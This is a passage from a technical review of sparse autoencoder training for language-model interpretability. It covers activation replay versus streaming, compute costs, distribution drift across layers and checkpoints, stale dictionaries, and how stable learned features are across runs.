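Repeated passes push a dictionary toward the minimum of the empirical cost on the stored set, not of the expected cost on new data. Gribonval, Jenatton and colleagues (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning and other Matrix Factorizations*, bounded the largest difference between the two costs over all allowed dictionaries. For $n$ atoms in $d$ dimensions and $U$ independent examples, the bound is roughly

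$$\sup_D\,\lvert f_U(D) - f(D)\rvert \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{n\,d\,\log U}{U}}$$

The guarantee holds for every dictionary at once, including whichever one training produces, so no amount of replay can overfit by more than this. But it is too weak to help at the size of an SAE. With 16,384 features, 4,096 dimensions and 20 million activations, the expression is about 7.5, while the loss on activations of length one cannot exceed 0.5. The theorem also assumes the best code for every example, which an encoder doesn't provide.

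**Why more passes can help.** Sharper results exist for linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, assume that the variance of the data along its $i$-th direction is $i^{-a}$ and that this direction contributes $i^{-b}$ to the signal. After $L$ steps of stochastic gradient descent on $N$ stored examples, the error above the floor set by noise and model size is roughly

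$$L^{-(b-1)/a} + \frac{L^{1/a}}{N}$$

The first term comes from weak directions that training has not reached yet, and the second from the model fitting noise in the stored examples. If $a > b$, the first term is still larger after one pass ($L = N$), and more steps help until the two are equal at $L = N^{a/b}$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, that is about $N^{1/3}$ passes, or 100 for a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The error then falls like $N^{-1/3}$, compared with $N^{-1/4}$ for one pass. If $b$ lies between $a$ and $a + 1$, one pass already achieves the best rate.

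The main condition behind this result also holds for SAEs, since their rare features receive a weak signal and are learned slowly. But the result also assumes Gaussian inputs, a linear model and plain gradient descent with one example per step, none of which holds for SAE training. Lin and colleagues list extensions to momentum, Adam and neural networks as open problems.

**A model that contains the coverage formula.** Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, analyse a case closer to the argument about rare features. Each input contains exactly one feature, a few features are common and many are rare, and the labels have no noise. Suppose that one presentation of a feature leaves a fraction $q$ of its squared error. For a feature of probability $p$, the expected fraction left after $r$ passes over $U$ examples, compared with $rU$ fresh ones, is

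$$\text{replay: } (1 - p + p\,q^{r})^{U}, \qquad \text{fresh: } (1 - p + p\,q)^{rU}$$

As the number of passes grows, the replay expression approaches $(1-p)^U$, which is the probability that the set lacks the feature.

With $p = 10^{-7}$, 20 million activations and 64 passes as before, suppose each presentation removes 10% of the remaining squared error. Replay then leaves 13.6% of the original error, and fresh data leaves almost none. If each presentation removes only 0.1%, replay leaves 88.3% and fresh data 88.0%. Repeats are therefore nearly as good as fresh examples for a feature the SAE learns slowly, but much worse for a rare feature it learns quickly. Real activations contain many features at once, so an SAE trained on repeats of a few examples may also learn their accidental combinations of features, an effect this model leaves out.

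Yan and colleagues prove that $K$ passes over a dataset work almost as well as one pass over $K$ times as much fresh data, as long as $K$ stays below a limit that grows with the dataset. The limit grows as a power of the dataset's size in the noise-free model with power-law frequencies, and as the logarithm of its size in ordinary regression with noise and a constant learning rate. They also trained a language model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, and the number of useful epochs again rose with dataset size. Koriagin and colleagues' formula omits this effect because its $R^*$ depends on the number of features but not on $U$.

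**Cases where a second pass does harm.** Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study the worst case among convex losses that may have kinks. With a step size $\eta$ of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, one pass over $N$ examples reaches the best possible error, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. From the second pass onward, the worst-case error after $T$ steps in total is of order

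$$\frac{1}{\eta T} + \eta\sqrt{T}$$

With the same step size and two passes, the second term no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. A smaller step size of $T^{-3/4}$ balances the terms, but the error is then of order $T^{-1/4}$, still worse than after one well-tuned pass. SAE losses also have kinks, so smoothness does not rule out this behaviour. But the theorem concerns problems constructed as worst cases, and the SAE experiments show nothing similar. Still, the theorem is a reason to tune the learning rate separately for replay instead of copying it from a streaming run.

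Repeating a batch can work better than drawing fresh data. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) studies a network learning a function that depends on only a few directions of its input. For some of these functions, two gradient steps on the same batch give the weights a clear overlap with the right direction, while a new batch at each step gives none in any fixed number of steps. After the first step, the network's internal values on the repeated batch already depend on the labels, and the second step can use this dependence. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and separate labels, but an SAE has no labels, and Gaussian activations would contain no sparse features for it to find.

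*Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) reports a similar advantage for models that learn mathematical tasks from examples. On modular multiplication, a model trained on 600 million single-use examples learned nothing. Another model also trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but it saw 25 million of them 18 times each and 150 million once. It reached 92% accuracy. These tasks have an exact rule that a model either learns or does not. In the SAE experiments on mathematical text and code, by contrast, EV rose steadily with the number of unique activations.

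Experiments on language models suggest that the timing of repeats matters. Chai and Xiong compared repeated passes over a whole dataset with a schedule that repeated each portion several times in a row. The consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while changing the order of the portions within each pass made a difference of less than 0.01. Koriagin and colleagues made complete passes, so their results may not apply to a replay pool that shows each activation several times in quick succession and then discards it.

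Minibatch size also affects how many passes are useful. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), with larger minibatches, repeated data performs nearly as well as fresh data for more epochs but fewer updates. The SAE grid used 4,096 activations per minibatch, and its pass counts could differ at the 131,072 that OpenAI has used. Strong weight decay may help when activations are reused many times, since it cut the overfitting penalty by about 70% in the language models of Lovelace and colleagues.

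### When storing activations beats streaming them

Storage savings and computing savings are not the same. If computing one activation costs $c_{\mathrm{LM}}$ and one SAE presentation costs $c_{\mathrm{SAE}}$, a fresh stream costs more than replay by the factor

$$\frac{P\,(c_{\mathrm{LM}} + c_{\mathrm{SAE}})}{U\,c_{\mathrm{LM}} + P\,c_{\mathrm{SAE}}}$$

This ratio, from Koriagin and colleagues, approaches $P/U$ when the language model accounts for nearly all of the compute. It cannot exceed $1 + c_{\mathrm{LM}}/c_{\mathrm{SAE}}$, because every presentation still requires an SAE update. They did not measure running times.

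By a rough estimate, running Llama-3.1 8B up to layer 15 takes about 7 billion arithmetic operations per token. Training the SAE takes about six operations per weight for each activation, which comes to 0.8 billion with 16,000 features and 6.4 billion with 128,000.

| | 16,000 features | 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended set for 1.28 billion presentations | 20 million | 160 million |
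| Storage saved | 64 times | 8 times |
| Computing saved | 8.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Largest possible computing saving | 9.7 times | 2.1 times |
| Computing saved with four uses per activation | 3.1 times | 1.6 times |

The last row describes a replay pool that shows each activation four times. For the wide SAE, it achieves most of the possible saving and still uses 320 million unique activations, twice the recommended number. A pool also needs little storage because it keeps replacing its contents. For a team that cares about rare features, repeating a large, changing supply of activations a few times seems better than making dozens of passes over a small set, provided that closely spaced repeats don't harm SAEs more than widely spaced ones.

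A small fixed set also needs far less storage. Twenty million activations from this layer take 153 GiB, compared with 9.5 TiB for 1.28 billion, so they fit in the memory of a large server and training no longer depends on fast disk reads. Replay saves much less compute if one stream can feed several SAEs at once. With ten 16,000-feature SAEs sharing a stream, replay reduces compute by a factor of only about 1.8.

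Recomputing the same activations on every pass avoids storage but saves no compute. New text is the better choice, since it takes the same compute and adds coverage. Streaming also makes sense when training the SAE takes more compute than running the language model, when the distribution of activations changes during training, or when the SAE is meant to find very rare features.

The GPT-4o SAE of Wang and colleagues, which has 2.1 million features and was trained on 136 billion tokens, is an example of the last case. At 1,250 unique activations per feature, about 2.6 billion stored activations would have been enough, each used about 50 times. But this SAE is 16 times wider than any in the replay experiments, and the fitted formula gives an $R^*$ of only about 1.8 at that width, so repeats would lose most of their value within a few passes. A feature active on one token in a billion would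 also have had two or three distinct examples in the stored set, compared with about 136 in the stream.

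## Activations that differ between layers and change as a model trains

The layers of a language model produce activations with different distributions, but that alone does not make an SAE's training data nonstationary. If the model's weights stay fixed and documents arrive in random order, an SAE for layer 12 receives examples from the same distribution throughout training. That distribution changes only if the source of the examples changes during training.

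The distribution of activations shifts while a sparse autoencoder trains if it receives activations from one layer after another, if the content of the corpus changes along the way, or if the language model is itself still training.

| Source of activations | Does the distribution change? | Would shuffling help? |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of a frozen model, documents in random order | No | Not needed |
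| All layers of a frozen model, mixed in every minibatch | No | Not needed |
| The layers of a frozen model, one after another | Yes | Yes |
| A corpus sorted by date or difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| A model that is still training | Yes | Only afterwards, with saved checkpoints |

Activations are hardest to handle when the model is still training, because the same text produces different activations at every step. Later activations do not yet exist when the SAE trains on earlier ones, so the two cannot be mixed at that point. A frozen model always produces the same activations from the same text, so switching layers or reordering the corpus changes only when each activation arrives, and mixing them restores a single distribution.

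### How activations differ between layers

The norm of residual stream activations generally increases from one layer to the next. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After subtracting each layer's mean, they also found that the average cosine similarity between a token's activations at neighbouring layers was higher in larger models, so a single layer changes the activation less in those models.

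When one SAE is trained on several layers, the layers with longer activations can dominate the loss. Suppose activations have length 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one, and the SAE fails to reconstruct 10% of the squared length at both. The squared errors are then 10 and 1,000, so the late layer contributes 99% of the loss. To prevent this, Lawson and colleagues standardized activations to mean zero and variance one before the encoder and divided the squared error by the activation's variance.

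Rescaling does not help when the activations of different layers vary most along different directions. Suppose layer A has variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, while layer B has the reverse. Both have the same total variance, so subtracting the mean and dividing by a common scale leaves the difference in place, and the direction that captures the most variance in A still captures the least in B. Real layers probably differ this way, because early layers mostly represent the token and its position, while later ones represent more of the surrounding context.

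### One SAE for all layers

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream at every layer. It is an ordinary TopK SAE, and each layer's activation counts as a separate training example, so a text of $T$ tokens in a model with $L$ layers supplies $TL$ examples. If $p_\ell$ is the distribution at layer $\ell$, the training distribution is

$$p = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell$$

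This mixture stays the same throughout training, so a multilayer SAE's training data is no more nonstationary than a single-layer SAE's. The dictionary minimizes the average loss over layers, so it may not be the best one for any single layer. Training takes about as much compute as training $L$ separate SAEs on the same text, so the benefit is a shared set of features.

With 64 times as many features as dimensions and 32 features active per activation, the SAEs left 8–11% of the variance unexplained on Pythia models, 21% on Gemma 2 2B and 30% on Llama 3.2 3B. Lawson and colleagues judged that these SAEs performed comparably to single-layer SAEs.

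They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones, since the residual stream carries information forward. To test this, they turned the activity of feature $j$ on token $t$ into a distribution over layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} z_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

Here $x_{t,\ell}$ is the token's activation at layer $\ell$ and $z_j$ is the feature's coefficient. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. If a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength, the variance is zero for each token but 9 over the two tokens together.

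Real features behaved much like this example. Over many tokens, the average feature's variance was 54–88% of the total variance for all features together, so most features were active at a wide range of layers. For a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the feature's variance over many tokens. The same direction therefore appears at different layers for different tokens, but usually not at many layers for the same token. TopK may exaggerate this effect, because a feature that drops from 32nd to 33rd place counts as inactive even if its signal has barely changed.

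Lawson and colleagues also tried to align the layers' directions before encoding. They used the tuned lens, an existing method that learns a linear map and an offset from each layer to the last one. They reversed the map after decoding. If mismatched directions had been keeping features from appearing at several layers, the alignment should have spread the features across more layers. The variance for a single token rose relative to the feature's own total, but the variance over many tokens fell to about 37–41% of the total for all features.

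### Starting from another layer's SAE

Neighbouring layers are similar enough that one layer's SAE is a useful starting point for another's. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs from nearby layers instead of starting from random weights (*Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*). Training converged much faster, and feature quality stayed the same or often improved. The transfer worked from earlier layers to later ones and the reverse.

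Fine-tuning an SAE on a new layer changes the activation distribution once, at the switch. The SAE may then lose features that were useful only for the old layer, but this does no harm if the trainer keeps a copy of the old SAE. Fine-tuning also makes layers harder to compare, since two SAEs may have similar features partly because one started from the other's weights.

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025) went further in *Group-SAE*, which puts similar neighbouring layers into groups and trains one SAE per group. They calculated the compute needed to collect activations and train SAEs for all layers on one billion tokens:

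| Model | Layers | Groups | Separate SAEs ($10^{18}$ operations) | Group SAEs ($10^{18}$ operations) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% |

Grouping layers saves compute only by reducing the number of SAEs to train, since the language model still has to run on all of the text. In this calculation, training a group SAE takes as much compute as training a single-layer one, so an SAE for two layers gets about half as many training examples from each layer. The multilayer SAE of Lawson and colleagues saved no compute because it was trained on every layer's activation for every token.

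SAE weights can also be transferred between models. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues did this using affine maps between the residual streams of small and large models, so that most of the training can take place on the smaller model.

### The cost of keeping an old dictionary

If the language model changes and the SAE doesn't, the dictionary becomes stale. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, calculated the cost for a simplified SAE without sparsity, whose dictionary consists of $k$ perpendicular directions of length one. Let $W$ be the matrix with these directions as columns. The reconstruction of a centred activation $x$ is $Px$, where $P = WW^\top$ projects onto the space that the directions span. Since $I - P$ is also a projection, the average error is

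$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - Px\rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[x^\top (I-P)\,x] = \mathrm{Tr}\big[(I-P)\,\Sigma\big]$$

where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is the covariance of the activations. The best projection keeps the $k$ directions with the largest variance.

Let $P_0$ be the best projection for the original model, and let $P_t$ be the best one after the model has changed and the covariance has become $\Sigma_t$. The staleness penalty is the old dictionary's error minus the error of a fully adapted one:

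$$S_t = \mathrm{Tr}\big[(I-P_0)\Sigma_t\big] - \mathrm{Tr}\big[(I-P_t)\Sigma_t\big] = \mathrm{Tr}\big[(P_t-P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big] \ge 0$$

In two dimensions with $k = 1$, suppose the original variances are 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The best direction is the first axis, and the error is 1. If training rotates the whole distribution by an angle $\theta$, an adapted dictionary still has an error of 1. The old direction now captures a variance of $4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta$ out of a total of 5, so

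$$S = 4 - (4\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta) = 3\sin^2\theta$$

A rotation of 5 degrees adds 0.02 to the error, 30 degrees adds 0.75, and 90 degrees adds 3. Because the loss hardly changes over the first few degrees, it is a poor early warning of drift.

In more dimensions, the penalty lies between two multiples of the same kind of term. If $\Theta$ is the set of angles between the old and new spaces, and $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal directions of $\Sigma_t$, then

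$$(\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1})\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert^2 \;\le\; S_t \;\le\; (\lambda_1 - \lambda_d)\,\lVert\sin\Theta\rVert^2$$

A change in variance without a rotation adds no penalty unless it changes which directions have the largest variance. If the first variance in the example grows from 4 to 8, the old direction is still the best one. If the second instead grows from 1 to 9, the other axis becomes the best direction, and the penalty for keeping the old one is 9 − 4 = 5.

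Real SAEs usually have more features than dimensions, so their columns typically span the whole space, and staleness makes reconstructions less sparse or less accurate. Suppose every activation lies along one of two perpendicular atoms, and the distribution then rotates by 30 degrees. The old atoms can still reconstruct each activation exactly, but need two coefficients instead of one. If the SAE may use only one, it fails to reconstruct a quarter of the activation's squared length.

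### SAEs on models trained on their own output

Gupte and colleagues measured staleness in language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output. They started from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and trained each for five generations on about 5.1 million tokens per generation, all written by the previous generation's model. A control model received the same amount of real text at each generation. By the fifth generation, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma.

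SAEs trained on the original Pythia fitted each new generation worse than the last, relative to the control. The gap grew in reconstruction error, explained variance and the number of active features. It appeared with BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries), and the widest of three BatchTopK dictionaries degraded most. On Gemma, the fit changed little at layer 5, but the gap was moderate at layer 12 and large and growing at layer 19.

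Fine-tuning the old SAE on each new generation closed most of the reconstruction gap, even at Gemma's layer 19. The activations were therefore still about as easy to describe with a sparse dictionary, but the old dictionary no longer matched them.

The individual features did not always recover. Gupte and colleagues trained simple classifiers, using either a few SAE features or all of them, on 35 tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic. On Pythia, classifiers using one to five features still did worse than the control's after fine-tuning, while those using all features did about as well, because the information was still present but had spread over more features. On Gemma, fine-tuning mostly restored performance.

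This can happen in the simplified model. If $Q$ is a rotation of the $k$ coordinates, replacing $W$ with $WQ$ gives the same reconstruction, because $WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$. A signal that was entirely in the first coordinate may now be spread over several. After a 45-degree rotation in two dimensions, for example, each coordinate carries about 71% of the signal's original strength. Sparsity normally discourages such rotations in an SAE, but near-equivalent dictionaries could still differ in this way.

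These results are all differences from the control, so they measure the effect of synthetic text, not how stale an SAE becomes during ordinary training. Each sequence of models came from a single training run, and text that degrades a model this quickly probably shifts its activations more than usual.

### Features across a model's own training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through ordinary pretraining. They trained separate TopK SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints, from random weights to the final step (143,000). They matched features between consecutive checkpoints by the correlation between their activations on the same 20,000 tokens, and accepted matches with a correlation of at least 0.5.

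Features appeared, disappeared and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Features that were active in many contexts lasted longest. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied activity.

The rate calculation may exaggerate the slowdown. Separate SAEs learn partly different features even on the same model, so in each comparison some features fail to match by chance. If the number of chance failures were constant, the rate per step would fall as the checkpoints got farther apart. The first two checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and some later ones are 40,000 apart, so this alone could produce a 40-fold fall. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint would show how many failures are due to chance.

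The SAEs were also trained on very little data. Each received at most 256,000 activations (4,000 updates of 64). On the smaller model, where each SAE had about 49,000 features, this was at most about five activations per feature, while Koriagin and colleagues needed about 1,250 per feature. Stecher and colleagues counted only features active on at least one token in 200, so their results leave out rarer features.

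They found about 50 features in each model that persisted through most of the checkpoints. By step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were nearly unrelated to the final ones and kept changing for most of the run. Putting the old decoder columns into the final SAE raised the language model's loss by 0.96 nats on Pythia-160M, about as much as removing the features (0.90). An SAE trained alongside a language model would therefore have to keep updating its decoder directions, even for features whose meaning had stopped changing.

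**One dictionary for all checkpoints.** Matching separate SAEs becomes unnecessary if one dictionary covers the whole training run. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did this for the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's last activation into a score for each vocabulary token and has one row per token. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reconstructs several related vectors from a shared code. Its reconstruction of token $v$'s row at checkpoint $t$ is

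$$\hat x_v^{(t)} = b^{(t)} + \sum_i a_{v,i}^{(t)}\, d_i^{(t)}, \qquad a_{v,i}^{(t)} = \begin{cases} z_{v,i} & \text{if } z_{v,i}\,\lVert d_i^{(t)}\rVert > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The coefficient $z_{v,i}$ is the same at all checkpoints, but the direction $d_i^{(t)}$ can change. A feature can gradually appear or disappear as its direction vector gets longer or shorter relative to its learned threshold $\theta_i$, but it keeps the same index $i$.

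Across 32 checkpoints each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, the dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance. They reconstructed Pythia-160M checkpoints left out of the fitting almost as well. In Pythia, the unembedding reorganized most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of the way through training). The strongest change fell in this interval for 20 of 21 dictionaries. OLMo's strongest change came at 1–3%, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

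The trajectories of individual features are less certain. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When He, Shen and colleagues left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. The timing also depends on the optimizer. In small models trained from scratch, raising the unembedding's learning rate from a quarter of its normal value to four times normal moved the typical feature's peak from step 128 to step 32.

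A crosscoder turns the changing stream back into a fixed dataset, because each example contains a vector's entire history. The histories come from one distribution even though the vectors within them change. However, training cannot start until all of the checkpoints exist, and the size of each example is multiplied by the number of checkpoints. Weights are compact enough for examples of this size. For activations, He, Shen and colleagues cite two earlier crosscoders, by Bayazit and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, that used 400 and 800 million tokens.

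### Giving old data less weight

A dictionary that has to follow a changing model needs to forget old activations. The online algorithm of Mairal and colleagues has a setting for this, $\rho$, which shrinks the running matrices slightly before adding each new example:

$$A_t = \Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)^{\rho} A_{t-1} + z_t z_t^\top, \qquad B_t = \Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)^{\rho} B_{t-1} + x_t z_t^\top$$

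Example $i$ then has weight $(i/t)^\rho$ at step $t$. With $\rho = 0$ all examples count equally. With $\rho = 1$ the newest 29% of examples carry half of the total weight, and with $\rho = 10$ the newest 6% do. Mairal and colleagues introduced $\rho$ to discard codes computed with early, poor dictionaries. It sped up convergence on datasets of at least 100,000 examples but did not help on smaller ones.

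For a stream that keeps changing, no fixed $\rho$ is enough, because 6% of a growing dataset is itself a growing number of examples. A constant forgetting factor $1-w$ keeps the memory at about $1/w$ examples instead. Suppose the quantity to estimate moves by $v$ per example, and each example measures it with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The average then lags behind by about $v/w$, and its noise has a variance of about $\sigma^2 w/2$. The total squared error is

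$$\frac{v^2}{w^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 w}{2}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad w = \Big(\frac{4v^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/3}$$

With $v = 10^{-6}$ and $\sigma = 1$, the best $w$ is about 0.00016, a memory of roughly 6,300 examples.

| Weighting | Lag after 1 million | Lag after 10 million | Noise after 1 million | Noise after 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ($\rho = 0$) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
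| $\rho = 10$ | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| Constant, $w = 0.00016$ | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Equal weighting gives the least noise but the most lag. With constant forgetting, both errors stay bounded, but neither goes to zero. The best achievable error is proportional to $v^{1/3}$, where $v$ is the speed of the drift, so halving $v$ reduces the error by only 21%. Forgetting too quickly makes the surrogate depend almost entirely on the current example and makes convergence unstable, according to *Online Convolutional Dictionary Learning* (2017), which applies a similar scheme to patterns that can appear anywhere in an image.

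Gradient-trained SAEs have no running matrices, so the learning rate determines how fast the influence of old data fades. With plain gradient descent at rate $\delta$, the memory along a direction of curvature $h$ is about $1/(\delta h)$ updates. At $\delta = 3\times10^{-4}$ and $h = 0.001$, this is 3.3 million updates. Rare features, which have low curvature, would therefore lag furthest behind a changing model, although Adam reduces the difference. A constant learning rate keeps the weights from settling completely on a fixed distribution. Tracking a changing distribution requires a constant rate, however, because an SAE stops adapting once its rate falls to zero.

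### Theory for a moving target

The convergence theorem of Mairal and colleagues does not apply when the distribution keeps changing. Their proof requires the expected loss on the next example to approach the average loss on past examples, but here a gap between the two can persist. The expected increases in the surrogate may then be as large as a constant divided by $t$, and the sum of such terms is infinite.

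With shrinking steps, the dictionary also eventually falls behind a target that moves at a constant speed, however slow. If the step at example $t$ is at most $c/t$, the dictionary can move at most about $6.9c$ between one million and one billion examples, while a target moving at speed $v$ per example travels about $10^9 v$.

A changing distribution is less of a problem if it eventually stops changing. If it stops at step $T$, the examples from before $T$ make up a fraction $(T/t)^{\rho+1}$ of the total weight at step $t$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows. With equal weights ($\rho = 0$), reducing this fraction to 10% takes nine times as many new examples as old ones. With $\rho = 10$, the number of new examples needed is only 23% of the number of old ones.

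Existing theory for moving targets concerns other problems. Online learning theory uses dynamic regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a sequence of solutions that may change at every step. *Unconstrained Dynamic Regret via Sparse Coding* (2023) gives bounds that are lower when a few patterns from a dictionary can describe the changing solution, but the algorithm is given the dictionary and does not learn it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Online dictionary learning for kernel LMS*, analysed an adaptive filter whose stored elements only partly match the current data, and noted that few if any earlier papers had studied dictionary updates in a changing environment. Their method drops obsolete elements and adds new ones, but uses them to build a nonlinear filter instead of sparse codes.

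No published theorem appears to guarantee that a learned sparse dictionary can follow a true dictionary that moves, but the recovery proofs suggest what a local result might look like. If each update of the algorithm by Arora and colleagues removes a quarter of the squared error, the distance to the true dictionary shrinks by about 13%. If the true dictionary also moved by $v$ per update, that distance would level off at around $7.5v$ plus the existing error floor. The drift would have to be slow enough to keep the learned dictionary within the small region where the proof applies, and the data would still have to meet the proof's strict assumptions.

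### Freezing, updating or retraining the SAE

A frozen SAE helps researchers measure how a model changes, because its features stay comparable before and after. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, used frozen Gemma Scope SAEs in this way while fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B on eight tasks in turn. They penalized changes in features that the current task did not use and required some change in features that it did use. The model kept an average of 93% of its score on each task, compared with 69% without protection and 90% with a standard method that protects individual weights.

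Stecher and colleagues observed that a model can rotate a feature's direction during pretraining but still use the feature for the same purpose. A frozen SAE registers this as a loss of the old feature, which can be misleading. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pretraining does. *Group-SAE* cites work by Kissane and colleagues on Gemma 1 and by Lieberum and colleagues on Gemma 2 in which SAE weights transferred between the base and instruction-tuned models.

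Existing SAEs do not always fit well, though. Ning and colleagues found that the public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance on their data. They trained a new SAE on the instruction-tuned model's activations at layer 20, and it explained about 90%. The gap may reflect differences in text and training method as well as changes in the model.

Updating the old SAE is a reasonable first step when its reconstruction gets worse. It saves training time and keeps the feature numbering, which matters because even automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars. But the results on Pythia show that good reconstruction after an update does not guarantee that the old labels still apply or that each feature is as informative as before. Gupte and colleagues did not train SAEs from scratch on the later generations, so they could not tell whether the features stayed less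 informative because of the old starting point or because the model had changed.

Retraining removes any dependence on the old dictionary, but the new features must be labeled again, and some differences from the old features will come from the new random initialization rather than from changes in the language model. The training text also has to suit the updated model. *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* describes a method for instruction-tuned models that replaces the usual practice of joining unrelated texts into blocks. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method had a mean squared error of 0.65, compared with 1.51 and 5.20 for two baselines that used blocks.

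## Whether learned features settle as data grow

Even when the language model is frozen and the stream is well mixed, features may keep changing direction after the loss has levelled off, and separate runs may settle on different features. Most of the evidence is about whether runs agree, with very little on how features change during a single run. A larger SAE can have features that a smaller one lacks even if both have settled, so comparing dictionaries of different sizes does not test whether features settle.

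### How to match features between dictionaries

Researchers usually match features between SAEs by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns. Many-to-one matching pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other SAE, so several features may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

The choice between many-to-one and one-to-one matching makes little difference. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used many-to-one matching and counted two features as the same if their similarity was at least 0.7. Of the features that matched under either rule, 97.8% matched under both.

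Adding matching conditions can lower the share of features counted as common to different sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched encoder and decoder directions separately and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. In one experiment by Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, about 50% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, but only about 35% met this stricter standard.

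A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is loose, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but it is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.14. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) checked this on pairs of real dictionaries by randomly rotating one dictionary in each pair, after which no feature had a match above 0.7.

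Whether features appear to settle can still depend on the similarity threshold. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small budgets with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B. Its last three columns count features whose encoder and decoder matchings agree and whose similarities both reach the threshold.

| Activations | Matchings agree | Similarity at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
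|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66% | 34% | 7% | 1% |
| 25 million | 81% | 66% | 36% | 9% |
| 50 million | 85% | 73% | 49% | 18% |

At 50 million activations, 73% of the features match the reference under the looser threshold and 18% under the stricter one. Most features recognizably resemble a reference feature long before they point in nearly the same direction as it.

The number of runs also affects the result. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They took one as an anchor and estimated the probability that each of its features, $d_i$, reappears in another run:

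$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\, \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

One rule, used with 96 runs, counts a feature as stable if $\hat p_i$, the estimated probability that it reappears in another run, is at least 0.95, and as unstable if $\hat p_i$ is at most 0.05. Lim and colleagues used three runs for most of their results, and they call a feature stable if it has a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it has a match in neither. A feature that reappears with probability 0.9 would count as shared in 90% of comparisons between two runs, as stable in 81% of comparisons among three, and as stable only about 3% of the time under the rule for 96 runs. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

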